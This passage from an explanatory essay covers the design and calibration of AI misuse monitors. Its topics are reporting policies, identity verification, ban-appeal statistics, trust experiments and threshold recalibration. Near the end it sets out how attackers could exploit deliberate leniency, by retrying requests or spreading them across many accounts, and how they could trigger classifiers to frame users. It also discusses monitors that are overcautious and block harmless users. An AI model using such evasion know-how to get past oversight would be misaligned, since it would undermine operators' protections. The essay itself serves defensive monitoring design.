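The main weakness of reporting only to the operator is that the operator may be the criminal. The model's provider could accept reports in such cases and have people investigate them, but some crimes would still go unreported. With false alarms this common, that loss is probably smaller than the harm from letting agents contact the police themselves. The agent can also still refuse to help with the suspected crime.

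Providers already report some users, usually on stronger evidence than a model's judgment. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 13% came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images. A hash match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, so it makes sense that the response with the most serious consequences relies mostly on matches.

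### Proving who you are

An innocent user can sometimes avoid a false alarm by proving their identity in advance. Suppose one in 50 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker. That 2% is above the 1% blocking threshold from the earlier example, so the operator should block them all. If only one in 5,000 verified security workers is an attacker, the chance for a verified user is 0.02%, and the operator should answer, which requires no change to the threshold or the detector.

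Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers this kind of exemption, but techtipsy complains angrily about its terms. Applicants must show an identity document, wait several business days, and let Anthropic store their data even if it had previously agreed not to, and they may still be rejected. The engineer instead used open-weight models hosted in the EU, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the security flaw, helped fix it, and checked that the fix worked.

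One complaint doesn't show how the programme treats most applicants, but each of these terms deters some honest people. A company with confidential code may not be able to let a provider keep its data, although the provider presumably needs records to investigate misuse. A security team can tolerate a wait of several days if it applies before it needs the exemption, but not if it has just discovered a break-in. A provider should therefore also have a faster route for emergencies, perhaps with temporary access and closer monitoring.

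Verification can also clear people who intend harm. A criminal may steal a verified account, and an employee with a genuine passport may have bad intentions. The operator should treat verification as strong evidence but keep monitoring verified users, with a higher threshold for blocking them.

### What appeals reveal

Users who trigger a false alarm can appeal. Anthropic publishes unusually useful figures on appeals, in *Platform Security* (2025) for late 2024 and in later reports for late 2025 and early 2026.

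| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). A year later, it banned more than 16 times as many accounts. Between late 2025 and early 2026, successful appeals rose even faster than bans. The bans may have become less accurate, the reviewers may have become more generous, or Anthropic may have been banning different kinds of accounts.

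The 42,000 reversals in 2026 amount to 0.37% of the bans, but the share of mistaken bans could be higher because about 96.5% of bans drew no appeal. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total.

That figure could easily be much too high. Spammers who open thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal each ban, so appeals probably come disproportionately from people with a good case. But innocent users also give up. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign, complains that ordinary users get "a form and silence". Reviewers can also repeat the original mistake, especially if they see the same evidence and the first verdict.

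The figures also combine several kinds of ban. Anthropic bans people for misuse, for breaking its terms of service, and for using Claude from unsupported countries. A harmless student in an unsupported country may be banned correctly under the rules, so an appeal would fail.

A random audit would give a better estimate of the number of mistaken bans than the appeals do. Suppose reviewers examined 2,000 of the roughly 11 million bans that were not appealed and found 40 mistakes, or 2%. That would imply about 220,000 mistakes in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 160,000 to 300,000. Reviewers would need enough evidence to recognise a mistake, and some banned accounts leave little. But even a rough audit would narrow the gap between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

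### Learning only from misplaced trust

People face a similar gap in their evidence about strangers. You find out when you trust someone who cheats you, but you usually never learn that someone you refused to trust was honest. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether this one-sided feedback makes people too cynical.

Dean's *The Trust Gap*, a psychologist's summary of the experiment, describes how 120 participants each watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to entrust each stranger with €7.50. If they did, the money grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. On average, trusting paid off if more than half of the strangers shared. Participants thought 52% would share, but 80% did.

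Some participants learned what a stranger had decided only if they had trusted that stranger, while others learned it every time. Those who always learned the decision raised their estimate of how many strangers were trustworthy to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. They were still a little too cynical, but much less so than participants who received one-sided feedback or none. Paying people for accurate estimates did not remove the cynicism, which suggests that it came more from a lack of information than from a lack of motivation.

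Fetchenhauer and colleagues discuss another explanation in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which is that people underestimate others because it is better to be safe than sorry. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why full feedback changed people's estimates so much. An operator shouldn't imitate this caution anyway, because the threshold already accounts for how bad a miss is, and inflating the prior for the same reason counts that harm twice.

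People also act less cynically than they think. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two earlier experiments in which participants expected 45% of strangers to return money in the first and 59% in the second, while 79% and 90% did. Given those expectations and the risks participants said they would accept, only 30% of them should have trusted a stranger, but 64% did in the first experiment and 56% in the second. Dunning and colleagues argue that people feel they ought to trust and dislike questioning a stranger's character. Nothing similar restrains a monitor that acts whenever its score passes a threshold, so any extra suspicion affects what it does.

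Monitoring logs have the same gap, because a blocked harmless action looks the same in the log as a blocked harmful one. When a monitor allows a harmful action, somebody may trace the damage back to it, so operators are more likely to discover that kind of mistake. If they adjust the monitor after each mistake they discover, they will tend to make it stricter.

The million-request service has a d′ of 3 and 100 harmful requests, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, so its best threshold is 2.27. Suppose the operator hears of one miss each month and lowers the threshold by 0.1 each time. After six months, misses have fallen from 23 to 9 per million requests, but false alarms have risen from about 11,700 to 47,500. The total harm from both kinds of error has risen by about 60%, even though the record of known incidents has improved.

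The feedback can also favour leniency, because operators learn only from the mistakes they hear about. Participants in the trust game always learned if a stranger cheated them, but an operator may never hear what somebody did with a dangerous answer. If refused customers complain and victims can't trace their losses, the operator may loosen the monitor too much.

### Recalibrating a monitor

To correct this, an operator has to collect evidence that the monitor's decisions would otherwise hide. Suppose the operator of the same service assumes that 1,000 requests per million are harmful, when the true number is 100. It sets the threshold at 1.5 and flags about 66,900 requests a month. Its mistakes do as much harm as 73,500 false alarms.

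1. **Review random samples of flagged and unflagged cases.** Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged requests and find three harmful ones, which implies about 100 among all 66,900. They also read unflagged requests, mixed in so that they can't tell which are which. Otherwise they may reason like the cynics Jamil Zaki describes in Scientific American's *Can Hopeful Skepticism Replace Harmful Cynicism?*, who look only for evidence that supports what they already believe.

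2. **Let some low-stakes flags pass.** The operator chooses a random 1% of flags in categories where a miss would do little harm, allows them, and watches what happens. Later messages may make clear what a sender wanted, and an agent's user may keep or undo its work. Even applied to every flag on this service, the experiment would spare 668 innocent users a month and let through about one harmful request, for a net cost of about 265 false alarms.

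3. **Re-estimate the base rate.** In tests, the detector caught 93% of harmful requests at this threshold, so 100 harmful flags imply about 107 harmful requests per million. If reviewers find more harmful cases among the unflagged requests than a 93% hit rate would allow, the operator should lower its estimate of the hit rate and raise its estimate of the base rate.

4. **Move the threshold on a schedule.** The new base rate gives a threshold of 2.24, and the total cost falls from 73,500 to about 35,000. The operator repeats the process every month or quarter. It can still tighten the monitor immediately after an attack, but the emergency setting should expire at the next review unless new evidence supports it.

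With only three harmful cases, the 95% interval for the base rate is wide, from about 22 to 314 per million. But if the threshold were set for either end of that range, the harm would be only about 44,000, still far less than 73,500. Reading 2,000 requests at five minutes each takes about 170 hours, so a few weeks of one person's work would remove roughly half the harm on this service.

### Attackers who look for leniency

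Security staff may object that attackers will exploit any deliberate leniency, and they are right if the experiment is designed carelessly. For example, if every flagged request has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The operator can prevent this by randomly selecting accounts instead of individual requests, and keeping the selection fixed until the next review. Retrying from the same account then doesn't help. An attacker with 100 accounts would still have a 63% chance of having at least one in the lenient group, so the operator should never apply the lenient treatment to the most dangerous categories. It can still have people review blocked requests in those categories, which reveals many false alarms without releasing any answers.

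Attackers can also exploit strictness, by framing a user or setting off a classifier on purpose. And the most suspicious judge isn't necessarily the hardest to fool. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical*, 85% of people would pick a cynic over a more trusting person to detect lies, but cynics are worse at identifying liars. This finding is about people and doesn't prove that cynicism causes their mistakes, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was also both too suspicious and bad at identifying liars in the cheating interviews.

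If attackers discover the lenient accounts, harmful requests will become more common there than in a comparison group under the normal setting. The operator should decide in advance how large an increase would end the experiment, and check for it daily instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.
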